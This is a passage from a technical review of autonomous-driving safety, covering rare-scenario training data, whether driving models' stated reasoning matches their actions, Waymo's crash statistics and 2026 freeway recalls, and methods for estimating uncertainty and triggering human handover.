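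|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.457; 71.4% | 0.534; 50% | 0.575; 50% | 0.683; 50% | 0.534; 58.8% |
| 10,000 random drives | 0.659; 25% | 0.670; 0% | 0.733; 0% | 0.936; 0% | 0.716; 11.1% |
| Random drives + NVIDIA events, real views | 0.743; 0% | 0.688; 0% | 0.758; 0% | 0.938; 0% | 0.764; 0% |
| Random drives + NVIDIA events, generated views | 0.747; 0% | 0.662; 0% | 0.717; 0% | 0.935; 0% | 0.748; 0% |
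| Random drives + NVIDIA and Waymo events, real views | 0.691; 12.5% | 0.691; 0% | 0.735; 0% | 0.958; 0% | 0.736; 5.6% |
| Random drives + NVIDIA and Waymo events, generated views | 0.699; 12.5% | 0.689; 0% | 0.765; 0% | 0.950; 0% | 0.748; 5.6% |

The random drives raised the average score from 0.534 to 0.716, about four-fifths of the best version's total gain. They probably helped by adapting the model to the cameras and data format, since 10,000 random drives would contain few rare events.

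Adding NVIDIA's rare events with generated views raised the average further, to 0.748, and this gain was about two-thirds of that from adding the same events with real views. All of the gain from generated views was at complex intersections. Scores for cyclists, uncommon vehicles and work zones fell slightly below those from random drives alone, whereas real views improved all four categories.

Adding Waymo's events with generated views reversed those small losses but made the model worse at complex intersections, which left the average unchanged. Real views of Waymo's events also made it worse there, so poor image generation was not the cause. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to the Waymo collection's content, which has few temporary routes and no human-directed traffic.

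These figures come from very few test runs. Liu and colleagues report testing on 53 events with two runs each, but the 61.1% collision rate they give for a second untrained model does not match any whole number of collisions in 53 events or 106 runs. The rates and averages do fit a total of 18 runs (17 for the baseline): eight at complex intersections, two with cyclists, six with uncommon vehicles and two in work zones. On those counts, the drop from 25% to zero at intersections would be from two collisions to none.

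With so few runs, a model with a true collision rate of 15% would have about a 5% chance of finishing all 18 without a crash. The drop from ten collisions in 17 runs to two in 18 is hard to explain by chance, so the random drives almost certainly helped. The differences between the versions with extra training are too small to show whether real or generated views work better.

### Training models to reason

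A reasoning model generates a written description of the scene and its planned action before it produces a path. Developers train such models on driving footage paired with written explanations. They hope that a model that has learned why drivers follow cones will follow them in a layout that was not in its training data.

Huang and colleagues added three kinds of annotation to their clips, using a language model to draft them and human experts to check most of the results. Spatial annotations describe where things are and how they are moving. Decision annotations explain what the car did. Counterfactual annotations classify other actions the car could have taken as safe, suboptimal or unsafe. The decision annotations were drafted with hindsight, because the model had access to the path the car went on to take.

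The nuReasoning benchmark measures how well models plan and answer questions about these scenes. Training Qwen3-VL-8B on the dataset raised its score on questions about alternative actions from 45% to 82%. But when it predicted a path over five seconds, its average error was always more than a metre. The model could identify pulling out as unsafe even though it couldn't predict precisely where the oncoming car would be.

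For planning, the benchmark combines five measures:

score = collision avoidance × staying on the drivable area × (0.3 × progress + 0.2 × comfort + 0.5 × similarity to the recorded driver)

The two safety terms multiply everything else in the score, so a dangerous path scores badly even if it is smooth. On a scale from 0 to 100, a model trained only on recorded paths scored 65.0, and one that also trained on all three kinds of annotation scored 73.1. Neither model wrote out reasoning while planning. A version that did scored 70.2, against 70.9 for the comparable version without written reasoning, and took 1.7 seconds instead of 0.2. A car at 50 km/h travels about 24 metres in 1.7 seconds.

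The annotations therefore helped as richer training material, and reasoning while driving added nothing. This doesn't fit well with Ed Olson's comparison to a 16-year-old who reasons through an unfamiliar scene. The test was also open loop, and its clips were selected the same way as the training clips, so it doesn't show what the model would do in a kind of situation the search had missed.

Training on rare clips also did not replace training on ordinary ones. The model trained on all three kinds of annotation scored 72.7 on NAVSIM, a benchmark that does not concentrate on rare situations, while the same design trained on NAVSIM data scored 82.0. Differences in sensors may explain part of that gap.

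### When actions don't follow the stated reasoning

Written reasoning is of little use at the lane closure if the car doesn't follow it. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) tests for this mismatch with KITScenes LongTail, a collection of 1,000 scenarios that includes road closures, accidents and bad weather. The researchers used a small language model to pick out the steering and speed changes described in each tested model's text, then compared them with the path that model produced.

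Across ten models, the path matched every stated action in 3% to 50% of scenarios. A single mismatch fails a scenario, so the share of individual actions that matched was higher, at 50% to 77%. In one example, the text correctly describes the right side of the lane as closed and gives the planned action as slowing down and steering left, but the path continues straight at the same speed.

Wagner and colleagues converted the stated actions into paths using a simple model of vehicle motion, and for eight of the ten models these paths were better than the originals. The exceptions were Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2, the best planners in the group. Both did slightly better when the researchers hid the reasoning from the part of the model that produces the path, and only moderately worse when they turned it into nonsense. Their paths evidently depend mostly on something other than the text.

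Wagner and colleagues nevertheless conclude that reasoning models generalise better to rare scenarios. Alpamayo 2 scored 5.06 on their planning measure, against 3.52 for the best model without reasoning. The human driver's actions, converted with the same motion model, scored 5.93. But AutoVLA, which also reasons, scored 3.13, below two of the three models that don't. The models also differ in size and training data, and the Alpamayo models plan just as well without their reasoning, so their lead is weak evidence that reasoning helps. The tests were also open loop. Engineers who review a drive should not take a sensible explanation as evidence that the car was about to act sensibly.

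### Measuring coverage

To decide what to search for or simulate next, developers need to know what their data lack. They usually start from a taxonomy, a fixed list of situation types, and check which types the data contain. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) uses a list of 95 types of traffic conflict from SHRP2, an American study that recorded everyday driving. The types describe how a crash might happen, such as a rear-end collision or a turn across another vehicle's path.

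The researchers first use sensor readings that indicate events such as sharp braking to pick out clips of about ten seconds. People label a few of these clips, answering yes or no for each type of conflict. The researchers train a vision-language model on the answers and use it to label many more clips. Finally, they train SCOUT, a much smaller model, to reproduce those labels from data that the car's perception software has already computed. SCOUT therefore needs little enough computation to run on a large archive, where counting the labels shows which types of conflict are scarce.

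Yildiz and colleagues acknowledge that SCOUT inherits errors from the model that supplied its labels. SCOUT also relies on the car's own perception, so if the perception software fails to register a worker's sign, SCOUT will probably miss it too. And if SCOUT answers yes for a type of conflict, the data include an example of it but may not include enough for the car to drive correctly.

Broad categories can also hide gaps. The NVIDIA and Waymo collections would both count as covering complex intersections, although only NVIDIA's includes people directing traffic. The lane closure might be grouped in a crash list with a drunk driver drifting over the centre line, since both are head-on conflicts, but they call for very different driving.

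Finer categories reduce this problem but soon become unmanageable. Dividing each of the 95 types by five kinds of weather, three kinds of lighting and ten road layouts gives 14,250 categories. Many would be empty, and the count alone wouldn't show which of those are dangerous and which almost never happen.

### Situations that nobody listed

A list of situations contains only what someone thought of or recorded, so covering every item on it doesn't show what is missing. The Good-Turing estimate of how likely the next clip is to show a new kind of situation can help only if the labels allow for new kinds. If every clip has to go into one of 95 types, the estimate falls to zero once each type has appeared at least twice, even if the fleet keeps encountering new situations. Engineers could keep the estimate useful by adding a "none of these" label and having people sort those clips into new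 kinds.

Generative models may not be limited to the list, because they can produce combinations that nobody specified. A model that has learned what snow, cones and road workers look like could show a worker directing traffic through a road closure in the snow, even if no car has ever recorded such a scene. Zheng and colleagues' driving model handled a new combination of familiar skills, so training on such scenes might well help.

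However, if a generator reproduces the frequencies in its training data, an event that occurs once in a million training clips will appear about once in a million generated clips. Developers can request unusual scenes instead, but they are then again limited to a list of scenes someone thought to include. A language model could write a longer and stranger list than a team of engineers, but it would still have no basis for identifying which scenes matter on real roads.

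Training also requires the right response to each scene. OpenLongTail takes it from the driver who was there, and RoboTron-Sim takes it from an agent with perfect knowledge of the simulated world. A newly invented video has neither source, so someone has to decide what the car should have done. The driving model can't be trusted to decide if it doesn't understand the situation. Invented scenes are easier to use for testing, because hitting a road worker is wrong even if the ideal path is unknown.

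The generator can also get behaviour wrong. If its training footage never shows a worker turning a sign from STOP to SLOW, the workers it generates may never turn theirs. A driving model trained on those scenes could learn to stop at the sign and stay there.

Neither OpenLongTail nor RoboTron-Sim tests whether generating new kinds of situations helps. OpenLongTail fills in the surroundings of real events, and RoboTron-Sim builds its dangerous events from a list of 13 types. A proper test would remove one kind of situation from the training data of both the generator and the driving model, generate new scenes without naming the missing kind, and check whether training on those scenes helps the driving model handle real examples of it in closed loop.

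## What the record of a large driverless fleet shows about coverage

A fleet in daily service meets road situations as often as they naturally occur, including ones that nobody thought to test. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, runs the largest driverless fleet in the United States. Its robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles with no human at the wheel by the end of June 2026, according to its online safety hub. Waymo argues that its cars' crash rate would not be so much lower than that of human drivers if the cars could not handle many of the difficult situations that human drivers face.

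The fleet's crash rate is much lower than that of human drivers. But its cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes during 2026, and the crash-rate comparison does not reflect those events.

### The comparison with human drivers

Waymo compares its number of crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and it counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

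| Outcome of the crash | Waymo's cars | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Waymo publishes the reductions and the number of crashes avoided, and the counts in the table are calculated from those figures. The intervals account for chance variation in Waymo's counts but treat the human rate as exact. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, notes that the company was still citing the 82% and 95% figures in November.

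Waymo's own safety researchers calculated the human crash rates used in the comparison and published their method in peer-reviewed journals. They use police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the counties where the robotaxis operate, excluding freeways. They count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. The per-vehicle rate is the fair comparison because Waymo counts only its own cars.

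The researchers then weight the human rate by where the robotaxis drive, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. They also raise the human injury rate by nearly half, because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. They don't correct the rates of airbag or serious-injury crashes for underreporting, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

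The 95% reduction in serious crashes is the most impressive figure but also the least certain, because the fleet had only three such crashes. Waymo counts a crash as serious only after it obtains a police report confirming the injury, and three late additions would lower the reduction to 90%. The average human driver is also fairly easy to beat, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. That average is the right comparison for estimating what happens when robotaxis replace today's drivers, but it doesn't show how the cars compare with a sober, attentive driver.

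Outsiders can repeat the calculation because Waymo publishes its mileage and identifies each crash in the federal records. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, used insurance claims instead of police reports. Across 25 million miles, it found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than among drivers overall. The gap was nearly as large when the study compared Waymo only with people driving recent models. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports the newspaper's more independent analysis of federal data. It found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, though its crashes in Los Angeles tripled last year as the fleet grew. The analysis does not compare Waymo's cars with human drivers.

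Even so, the reduction is too large for any of these weaknesses to explain, though its cause is less certain. The cars had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers, and two single-vehicle crashes, compared with 72 expected. A car that watches every direction at once, keeps to the speed limit and never drinks would avoid many such crashes without knowing anything about rare situations. Human drivers cause injuries largely by handling ordinary situations badly, so a fleet can have a far better average than they do while its training data still miss many rare situations.

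### What the mileage can prove

Suppose fatal crashes happen at random at a rate of r per mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is then e^(−rn). If a fleet drives n miles without a fatal crash and this chance is below 5%, engineers can rule out a rate of r or higher with 95% confidence. Setting e^(−rn) to 0.05 gives n ≈ 3/r.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation did this calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The US rate at the time was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse than human drivers. No company could come close to that distance then, but Waymo had almost reached it by the end of June 2026. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles*, reported that the fleet was driving more than 4 million miles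 a week that month. If that pace held, the fleet passed 275 million miles in early July and had driven over 350 million by the end of November.

That total applies only if nobody died, and Waymo's comparison doesn't show whether anyone did, because it counts deaths together with serious injuries. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to nearly 580 million. The 1.09 figure also covers every kind of American road, while Waymo's cars mostly drive on city streets, and Waymo advises against using a national average. The company says it has too few miles to judge its effect on fatalities.

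The calculation also treats all the miles as if one driver had driven them, although Waymo keeps changing its software. At 4 million miles a week, a single software version would need more than a year to cover 275 million miles, and that distance would support at most the modest claim that it is "no worse than human drivers." Measuring a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, enough for about 96 deaths at that rate. Driving that far at 4 million miles a week would take 42 years.

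Serious injuries are easier to judge than deaths because they are more common. Human drivers on these streets have a crash with a serious injury or death about once every 5 million miles, so we would expect them to have dozens over 271 million miles. The 95% reduction is therefore statistically solid, even though the fatality record is not.

The same arithmetic limits what mileage can show about any one kind of rare situation. If a kind comes up once in a million miles, the fleet had encountered it about 271 times by the end of June. If the cars had handled every one of those encounters correctly, that would show with 95% confidence that their failure rate in that situation is no more than about 1%. For a kind that comes up once in 10 million miles, a perfect record would show only that the failure rate is no more than about 10%. Crash counts are even weaker evidence, because a car can do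 the wrong thing many times before anyone is in the way.

### The freeway incursions of spring 2026

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025. Problems began the following spring, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo wrote and filed with NHTSA on 17 June.

On 11 April a robotaxi in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign and into a freeway construction zone. Five similar events followed on 19 April. The road authorities had planned these closures in advance, so the information existed before the cars arrived. A Waymo safety committee began meeting on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until the company had measures in place to improve the cars' awareness of and response to closures.

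On 18 May seven robotaxis in the Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closure and into lanes with active construction. One passenger that month, Elliot Slade, said his car sped up among construction signs and flashing lights while police chased it, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The committee restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, and on 8 June Waymo decided to recall all 3,871 vehicles with the affected software. (A recall of this sort is a software update, and the cars don't go back to a factory.)

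According to Waymo's filing, the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave more weight to avoiding other freeway hazards than to staying out of the zone, or both.

The amended filing of 2 July, also published by NHTSA, describes the remedy. New software improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority over other hazards, and made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars away from planned closures. It began the update on 16 June, started to resume freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every driverless vehicle by 29 June. Passengers noticed the return later, and *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported it on 29 July.

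### The failures after the recall

The problem came back in the autumn. Waymo's next filing lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* on the car-enthusiast site AutoSpies. On 5 November, three robotaxis entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

A different failure on 6 November attracted more attention. Highway patrol officers were running a traffic break on Interstate 280. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, a patrol car turns on its lights and zigzags slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass, which clears a stretch of road ahead for a crew or a crash scene. Drivers usually work out what the officer wants, even if they have never seen a traffic break before. The robotaxi tried to get past,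 and video shows an officer swerving in front of it to slow it down.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways on 11 November, for both testing and passenger service. It announced the order on 17 November. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes the department's finding that the cars "pose an imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV stressed that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action for the similar incidents in May. To return to the freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations.

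Waymo stopped driverless freeway service in its other markets too, and on 19 November it filed two more recalls. They cover 4,488 vehicles, the entire driverless fleet, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One recall concerns events involving closed freeway lanes. Waymo said these had caused no collisions or injuries and it was still working on the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The restriction still appeared to be in force on 1 December, and the DMV has given no date for a decision.

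The other recall concerns a crash on 8 May at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. An officer signalled the robotaxi to stop, and it did. Then passing traffic briefly hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car rolled forward into another vehicle. The case resembles that of the worker with the STOP sign at the lane closure. The car had detected the officer and interpreted the gesture correctly, but it didn't keep following the instruction once the officer was out of sight. Waymo finished updating its software for this problem on 6 November, the same day as the traffic break.

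### Why a known category kept failing

By October, closed freeway lanes were a rare situation that Waymo already knew well. It had its own recordings of at least 13 incursions, had analysed the causes and had sent a remedy to every car. In the terms of the Good-Turing estimate, this kind of situation was already in the log, so collecting more miles to discover it would have achieved nothing.

One explanation is that the category was too broad. A sign at a closed ramp, a row of cones between two lanes and a patrol car weaving across a freeway all mean that drivers must keep out of a stretch of road, but they look nothing alike. A car can learn to obey the sign and still drive between the cones. The public descriptions of the autumn incidents don't give enough detail to show whether those closures differed from the ones in May.

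Missing examples may not have been the whole problem. If a car recognised the cones but drove between them because it gave another hazard more weight, thousands more pictures of cones would have changed little. The developers would need examples, rewards or rules that taught the car which hazard to prioritise. Measuring coverage as a percentage of situations doesn't distinguish a car that never saw a closure in training from one that recognises a closure and responds badly.

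In his June essay, *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Phil Koopman counts the construction zones as the third strike and argues that the repeated failure of quick fixes casts doubt on how Waymo validates them. He also asks whether end-to-end learning is to blame, but the recall filings don't show whether it is. The autumn incidents strengthen his main point because they happened after Waymo had completed a formal recall, which goes well beyond a quick fix. Waymo's school-bus recall followed a similar course.

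The remedy may have worked better than the 11 autumn incidents suggest, because the fleet may have been meeting many more closures than in spring. Waymo has not said how many closures its cars passed correctly, or how many freeway miles they drove before and after the June update. If the cars had, hypothetically, handled 10,000 closures correctly in that period, the failure rate would be about 0.1%, and the remedy might have worked well. People drive into closed lanes too, and Waymo's comparison has no human benchmark for that. The record shows that the remedy was incomplete, but not how much, if at all, it improved the cars.

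Even a low average rate could be unacceptable to a road crew, because the incursions came in groups. There were five on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three at a single closure on 5 November. Human drivers make mistakes mostly independently of each other, but robotaxis share software. This lets one improvement reach every car at once, but it also means that if one car misjudges a row of cones, the next may well do the same. Such linked errors also weaken the statistics, since the formula behind the 275 million miles assumes independent events.

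### Whether the cars asked for help

None of the public accounts shows that any of the cars asked a remote assistant for help before entering a closure. Both versions of the June filing describe the cars entering the zones, but neither mentions a request beforehand. The DMV's statement, as news outlets quote it, does not mention one either. The remedy includes more remote assistance for a car that has already entered a construction zone, which would help it get out but would not have kept it from going in.

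A recall filing has no section for requests for human help, so their absence does not prove that the cars made none. But the descriptions fit a car whose software registered no uncertainty. Andrew Hawkins, transportation editor of the Verge, said in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026) that one car rolled straight through a construction site without braking. If the cars never requested help, these were silent failures. If some did, the fault lay in the response or its delay, and the remedy would be quite different. Waymo's logs must record whether the cars requested help, and regulators could require the company to disclose this.

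### Flooded roads

Another weakness emerged that same spring, when an empty robotaxi reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on into it. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles.

Perception had worked at least in part, because the car detected the danger and slowed down as if for a puddle. Slowing down is a reasonable compromise between stopping and continuing in many uncertain situations, but on a flooded road the car can still lose control.

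Waymo's first remedy, applied on the day of the incident, was to restrict where and when its cars could drive. It used weather controls and map changes to make the cars less likely to reach a flooded high-speed road, but did not change how they responded to water. Developers can apply such a restriction within hours, while retraining takes longer and may not work. But the restriction depends on predicting where the water will be, and in May Waymo had to suspend service in parts of Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets.

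### Why the record does not isolate coverage

The flood remedy shows why Waymo's crash record is a poor measure of how well its training data cover the road. When the company withdraws its cars from conditions they handle badly, the average crash rate over the remaining miles can fall even if the cars drive no better. The freeway ban has the same effect. The comparison already excludes freeways, because Waymo says it has too few miles there for a statistical test, and the cities it covers have little snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also caution that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance.

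Those maps reduce the amount of training data needed. With the lanes, kerbs and signals already mapped, a car can focus more on whatever has changed, and a map update can route the whole fleet around a closure that none of the cars would recognise. Hand-written rules can also replace learning. Slowing down in a possible construction zone could be such a rule or a learned response, and the filing doesn't specify which.

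The effect of remote assistance is even harder to separate out. Waymo describes it as part of the reason the company has been able to expand safely, so some crashes may have been avoided because a person told the car which way to go when its software was uncertain. The fleet's record can't show whether the car would have managed alone, so it supports combining training with handover at least as much as training alone.

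None of this counts against the robotaxis as a service, because passengers and pedestrians have little reason to care whether a map, a rule, a neural network or a remote worker prevented a crash. But it matters to a developer deciding whether to spend the next year collecting rare situations or improving how cars ask for help. To compare the two, engineers would need to know how often the cars met each kind of situation under each software version, and how often they handled it unaided, asked for help, or got it wrong without asking. However, the downloadable data on Waymo's safety hub cover miles and crashes.

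## How a driving system estimates its own uncertainty

Handover depends on the car's estimate of its own uncertainty. If that estimate stayed low while Waymo's cars drove between the cones of a closed freeway lane, it would not have triggered a handover, and even skilled remote staff could not have kept the cars out.

### Why a confidence score can mislead

A network that chooses between options produces percentages that look like a measure of certainty. To calculate them, it raises the constant e to the power of each option's raw score and divides each result by the total. At the lane closure, raw scores of 2 for following the paint and 1 for following the cones become 73% and 27%, while scores of 10 and 5 become 99.3% and 0.7%. In many common designs, the raw scores can keep growing as an input moves away from the training data, so a very strange scene can produce a percentage close to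 100. The percentages also have to add up to 100 even if the right response isn't among the options.

*Long-Tail Prediction Uncertainty Aware Trajectory Planning for Self-driving Vehicles* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2022) points out that a model learns its probabilities from the same long-tailed data as its predictions, so the probabilities can also be wrong where data are sparse.

Engineers can check whether a network's confidence percentages are right on average, a property called calibration. If a network assigns 99% confidence to each of 100,000 choices, about 99,000 should be correct. But suppose 100 of those choices came from unfamiliar scenes and the network got all of them wrong, while it got 99% of the rest right. Its overall accuracy would be 98.9%, close enough to 99% to pass the check.

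End-to-end planning can make uncertainty in perception even harder to detect. According to *SUPER-AD* (2025), the planner has no mechanism to recognise or compensate for this uncertainty when a scene is ambiguous or poorly observed.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the scene itself. Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021), in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, give the example of an intersection where something blocks the view, and no amount of training data would reveal whether another vehicle is about to emerge. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, so suitable data can reduce it. It arises, for example, when a system trained only on normal driving encounters a speeding driver or an accident.

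If a parked van blocks the car's view, the car should slow down without waiting for a remote assistant's answer, because she is watching the car's cameras and can't see behind the van either. Handover is more useful when the car sees a row of cones but can't tell what they mean, because the assistant probably can.

A single percentage mixes the two kinds. To separate them, engineers compare the predictions of several models using entropy, a measure of how evenly a prediction spreads its probability. For options with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. It is 0 bits when one option has all the probability and 1 bit when two options have half each. For any set of models,

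entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of the individual predictions + disagreement between the models

The average entropy estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the disagreement estimates epistemic uncertainty. Disagreement is never negative, because averaging different predictions can only spread the probability more evenly.

Suppose two models both give a 50% chance that a vehicle will emerge at the blocked intersection. Each model's prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does their average, so the disagreement is zero. At the lane closure, one model gives 95% to the paint and the other gives 95% to the cones. The average is again 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit. But each model's prediction has an entropy of only 0.29 bits, which leaves 0.71 bits of disagreement.

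For numerical outputs such as positions and speeds, variance replaces entropy. The total variance is the average of the models' own variances plus the variance of their mean predictions. Hoel and colleagues' driving agent estimates the future reward of each action and switches to a predefined backup policy if either kind of variance is above its threshold.

The calculation depends entirely on the models in the set. If both models assigned the paint a probability of 95%, the disagreement would be zero and the total uncertainty only 0.29 bits, even though the paint leads into a trench.

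### Ensembles and dropout

The most direct way to get several models is to train them separately. Engineers start each network from different random parameters, often give each one a different random sample of the training data, and measure how much their outputs differ on a new scene. The networks learn to give similar answers where examples are plentiful, but their answers differ more where there are none because of their different starting parameters. Hoel and colleagues increase this effect by adding a fixed, untrained network with random parameters to each trained one. Training compensates for the random part only where there are data.

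An ensemble alone does not guarantee a minimum level of performance. *Dynamically Conservative Self-Driving Planner for Long-Tail Cases* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2023) describes a planner that forecasts how well a planned action will turn out under each model and uses a low forecast as a lower bound on performance. The bound holds with 95% probability only if there is a 95% probability that one of the models correctly describes how other road users will behave, and nothing ensures this in a truly new situation.

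Computing power is another limit. Running ten prediction models takes about ten times as much computing power as running one, although the 2022 planner by Zhou and colleagues still ran ten updates a second with ten models. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues, 2026) uses a design that needs less computing power, in which one shared network processes the sensor data and several small heads evaluate the result. But if the shared network drops a detail, such as the sign in a worker's hand, none of the heads receive it, and they may all give the same wrong answer.

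Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. During training, dropout randomly switches off some of the network's units at each step so that the network doesn't rely too much on any one of them. Engineers normally disable dropout after training, but in the Monte Carlo version they leave it on, run the same scene through the network perhaps 20 times with different units switched off, and measure how much the outputs vary. Under some mathematical assumptions, this variation approximates the uncertainty that a full statistical treatment of the parameters would give. It doesn't guarantee a particular error rate, and its size depends partly on how many units the engineers switch off. Because all the runs use the same learned parameters, a firmly learned mistake will tend to appear in every run.

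### Novelty detectors and failure predictors

An out-of-distribution detector measures how unusual a scene is. Engineers record the network's internal activity on the training data, fit a statistical model to it, and score each new scene by how improbable the resulting activity is under that model. A high score indicates an unfamiliar scene, but it doesn't guarantee that the network will make an error. A lorry with a bizarre paint job may score high even though it needs no special driving, while Koopman's construction worker holding a stop sign may score low because every part of the scene is familiar.

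Engineers can instead train a second model, called a failure predictor, to tell scenes in which the driving system failed from scenes in which it succeeded. *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2018) describes an early version that learned to predict whether the driving model's speed or steering would go wrong within the next two seconds. Such a predictor can ignore harmless scenes that are unfamiliar, but its measured accuracy applies only to failures like those it trained on. Zhou and colleagues (2023) similarly object that risk detectors in general are limited to known or already seen cases.

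### Conformal calibration

The scores from all these methods have no fixed meaning, but conformal calibration can relate them to an error rate by ranking them. Suppose a developer has the uncertainty scores from 99 recorded failures and wants to miss at most 5% of future ones. The developer sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest score. If the next failure comes from the same source as the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible places in the ranking. Only the lowest five places are below the threshold, so the chance of a miss is at most 5%.

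The argument works for any score, though a bad one will cause many false alarms. It assumes that the next failure is statistically interchangeable with the recorded ones, but nothing about how the data are distributed. A new city, a software update or a new kind of situation can break that assumption, so the guarantee is weakest under new conditions, where it is most needed.

The guarantee also covers failures only on average. If 3% of failures happened at lane closures, the car could miss all of those and still meet the 5% target. A stricter target needs more recorded failures. With 99, the lowest miss rate the method can guarantee without raising an alarm in every scene is 1%.

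### Setting the threshold

The car hands over control when its uncertainty estimate u exceeds a threshold τ. Developers can choose τ to limit the share of dangers the system misses, as in the conformal example, or to limit false alarms. In theory, the car should hand over when the probability of failure, multiplied by the harm a human would prevent, is greater than the harm or disruption the handover would cause. That rule requires a probability of failure, which a raw uncertainty score doesn't provide.

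Some common rules for deciding when a system should request help suit research better than roads. Abouelazm and colleagues record an agent's recent uncertainty values and have it consult an expert when its uncertainty exceeds a chosen percentile of them. This works for them because the agent is still learning in a simulator, so its uncertainty keeps changing, and the expert is another driving policy. On a road, a trigger at the 95th percentile would fire in about 5% of judgements even if nothing dangerous had happened.

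Another rule maximises the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) uses it for some of its monitors. The rule weights a percentage point of each rate equally, so if only one mile in 10,000 is dangerous, following it could mean nearly 10,000 extra false alarms to catch one more danger.

### Robust imitative planning

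The best-known early test of ensemble uncertainty in driving is *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2020). Filos, Tigas and colleagues trained several networks, each on its own random sample of expert driving data. Each network estimates how likely an expert would be to drive a proposed path, and the variance of the logarithms of these estimates measures epistemic uncertainty.

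The method, called robust imitative planning, also uses the ensemble to choose a path. A cautious version scores each path by the lowest estimate from any network and picks the path with the highest score. If two networks give a left swerve a high estimate but a third rates it as something no expert would do, the car avoids it. A less cautious version averages the logarithms of the estimates.

On recorded drives in Boston, the cautious version's path was 3.29 metres from the human driver's on average, compared with 3.64 metres for a comparable single network. But the researchers couldn't ensure that those drives were new to the networks, so they built a set of novel scenes called CARNOVEL in the CARLA simulator. They trained every method on one simulated town and tested it on road layouts missing from that town, including roundabouts, hills and turns at unusual angles. A run succeeded if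 the car reached its destination without a crash or traffic violation.

| Novel scene | Runs | Single network | Ensemble, averaged | Ensemble, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual turns | 70 | 74% | 84% | 87% |
| Hills | 40 | 70% | 98% | 88% |
| Busy town | 110 | 47% | 65% | 63% |
| Roundabouts | 50 | 20% | 38% | 42% |

The ensembles did better than the single network in every setting, though the difference on unusual turns could be due to chance. Results also depended on how the planner used the ensemble. A version that rated each path by its highest estimate finished only 6% of the roundabout runs. In the busy town, an older method that received exact information from the simulator matched the ensembles at 65%.

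To test whether uncertainty gave warning of infractions, Filos and colleagues collected 50 scenes in which each method crashed and recorded its uncertainty four seconds earlier. They concluded that the ensemble's variance was a useful detector, but that the single network's estimate of how likely its own path was could not detect the crashes. They plot this result but give no detection rate or false-alarm rate in the text. The result supports using disagreement among the ensemble's networks as a warning sign, but doesn't show how often a car would interrupt someone unnecessarily.

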